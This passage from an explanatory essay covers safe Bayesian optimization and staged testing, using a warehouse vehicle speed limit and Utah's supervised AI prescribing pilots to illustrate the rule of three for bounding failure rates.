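The calculated widths should have kept violations to at most 1% of runs, or about 100. Setting the roughness very high isn't a good solution, because it can make the confidence range so wide that the algorithm can't approve any new test.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, which determines what is safe using only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error. If the clearance sensor can be off by 0.5 cm, LoSBO subtracts that from the reading, and the first step ends at 9.1 km/h instead of 9.2. LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting if both numbers are valid. It isn't guaranteed to find the best safe setting, but it performed better than the safe version of SafeOpt on several types of function.

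Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most practical applications still use a rule-of-thumb width rather than one derived from theory. They acknowledge that this often invalidates the guarantee but can still produce usefully cautious behavior. For the Lipschitz constant, they suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, though the simulation's result depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

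Recent methods still depend on strong assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different kinds of measurement noise but assumes the roughness is known. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that each test is safe with high probability, provided the user supplies some safe starting settings. The warehouse could use its ten recorded runs for that.

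*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes another approach, in which the user chooses an acceptable rate of violations and the algorithm becomes more cautious whenever the actual rate exceeds it. The width doesn't have to be right in advance, but the algorithm has to violate the limit to detect that it was not cautious enough.

Even a perfect method of this kind can leave safe settings blocked. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) defines the best achievable result as the best setting within the region that an algorithm could establish as safe from its starting points. If the vehicle shook dangerously at 9 km/h but ran smoothly at 10, small steps from 8 km/h would never reach the safe range around 10.

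### The rule of three

When a test has only two outcomes, such as the load staying on or falling off, the warehouse can still estimate the risk by counting. Suppose each run at some speed has a probability p of failure. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

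The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This is the earlier tolerance-limit calculation with failures in place of fast runs. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% for 100 runs.

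The warehouse could raise the limit to 8.5 km/h, make 100 supervised runs, and continue to 9 km/h only if nothing goes wrong. But only runs faster than 8.0 km/h test the new limit. If one run in ten is that fast, 100 runs provide ten tests, and even if all ten succeed, the failure rate above 8.0 km/h could be as high as 26%. Success at 8.5 km/h also doesn't bound the failure rate at 9 km/h, so each stage needs its own trials.

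### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For a stage covering 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
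3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

If none of the first 100 prescriptions contained a dangerous error, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such errors. After 500 patients without a dangerous error, the bound would be 0.6%. These bounds apply to future patients only if those patients resemble the earlier ones and physicians notice every dangerous error.

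The bounds also depend on what counts as a failure. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements among 100 patients would be less than 2%. Many disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, so a pilot needs separate standards for disagreement and harm.

The first stage is safer than a test drive because a bad prescription that a physician catches in advance is counted in the statistics but never reaches the patient. In the second stage, the patient may use the treatment before anyone reviews it. This risk is easier to accept because the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, and the system can choose only from preapproved treatments.

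Utah is relaxing supervision, not widening the boundary on what the system may prescribe. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its exemption to offer anything outside its approved proposal, and changing the proposal requires written approval signed by all parties. Keeping that boundary in place makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the later stages involve the same kinds of decision as the first.

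Another Utah pilot sets numerical conditions for moving to the next stage of review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, clinicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, and then check monthly samples. The system could pass the first stage with four disagreements, but its true disagreement rate could then plausibly be as high as 3.6%. With nine disagreements in the second stage, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%.

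Reviewing only a sample slows down learning. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewers will check 10% of AI prescription renewals in the pilot's second phase. Out of 1,000 cases, they would check only 100. If they chose those 100 at random and found no errors, the other 900 could still plausibly contain about 27.

Before Doctronic's pilot reached that phase, Utah's medical licensing board called for its immediate suspension, in an April 2026 letter that 11 of the 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), notes that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Being able to reverse a stage is essential because passing one never shows that the failure rate is zero.

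### When a single failure is too many

Testing is usually much better than extrapolating if failures are reversible. Suppose the load slides off on one trip in 20 at 10.5 km/h. A warehouse that adopted that speed untested and made 10,000 trips a year would lose about 500 loads a year. If it tested the speed first and stopped at the first failure, it would lose one. Losing one load is acceptable if it is flour, but not if it is a drum of acid that could fall on someone.

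Fiedler and colleagues similarly consider a few crashes acceptable if the robot can crash without damage, because bolder exploration may lead to better results. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that allow a fixed number of failures. When one failure could destroy the robot or harm a patient, that number is zero, so there can be no trial period for adjusting the safety settings.

The rule of three helps little with irreversible harm. Showing that a speed kills someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trips without a death. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the first 3,000 trips would have a 95% chance of causing at least one death. Even a 99% guarantee that a search will cause no violations may not be enough, because if a hundred warehouses each ran one search, up to one of those searches could be expected to cause a violation.

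The warehouse can sometimes make the failure reversible by testing with sandbags on a closed track. The results apply only as far as sandbags behave like the real load. If no realistic substitute exists, the vehicle shouldn't test speeds above 8.0 km/h. Asking a driver to try 9 km/h would be the same test with a person on board, unless the driver already has good reason to think that speed is safe.
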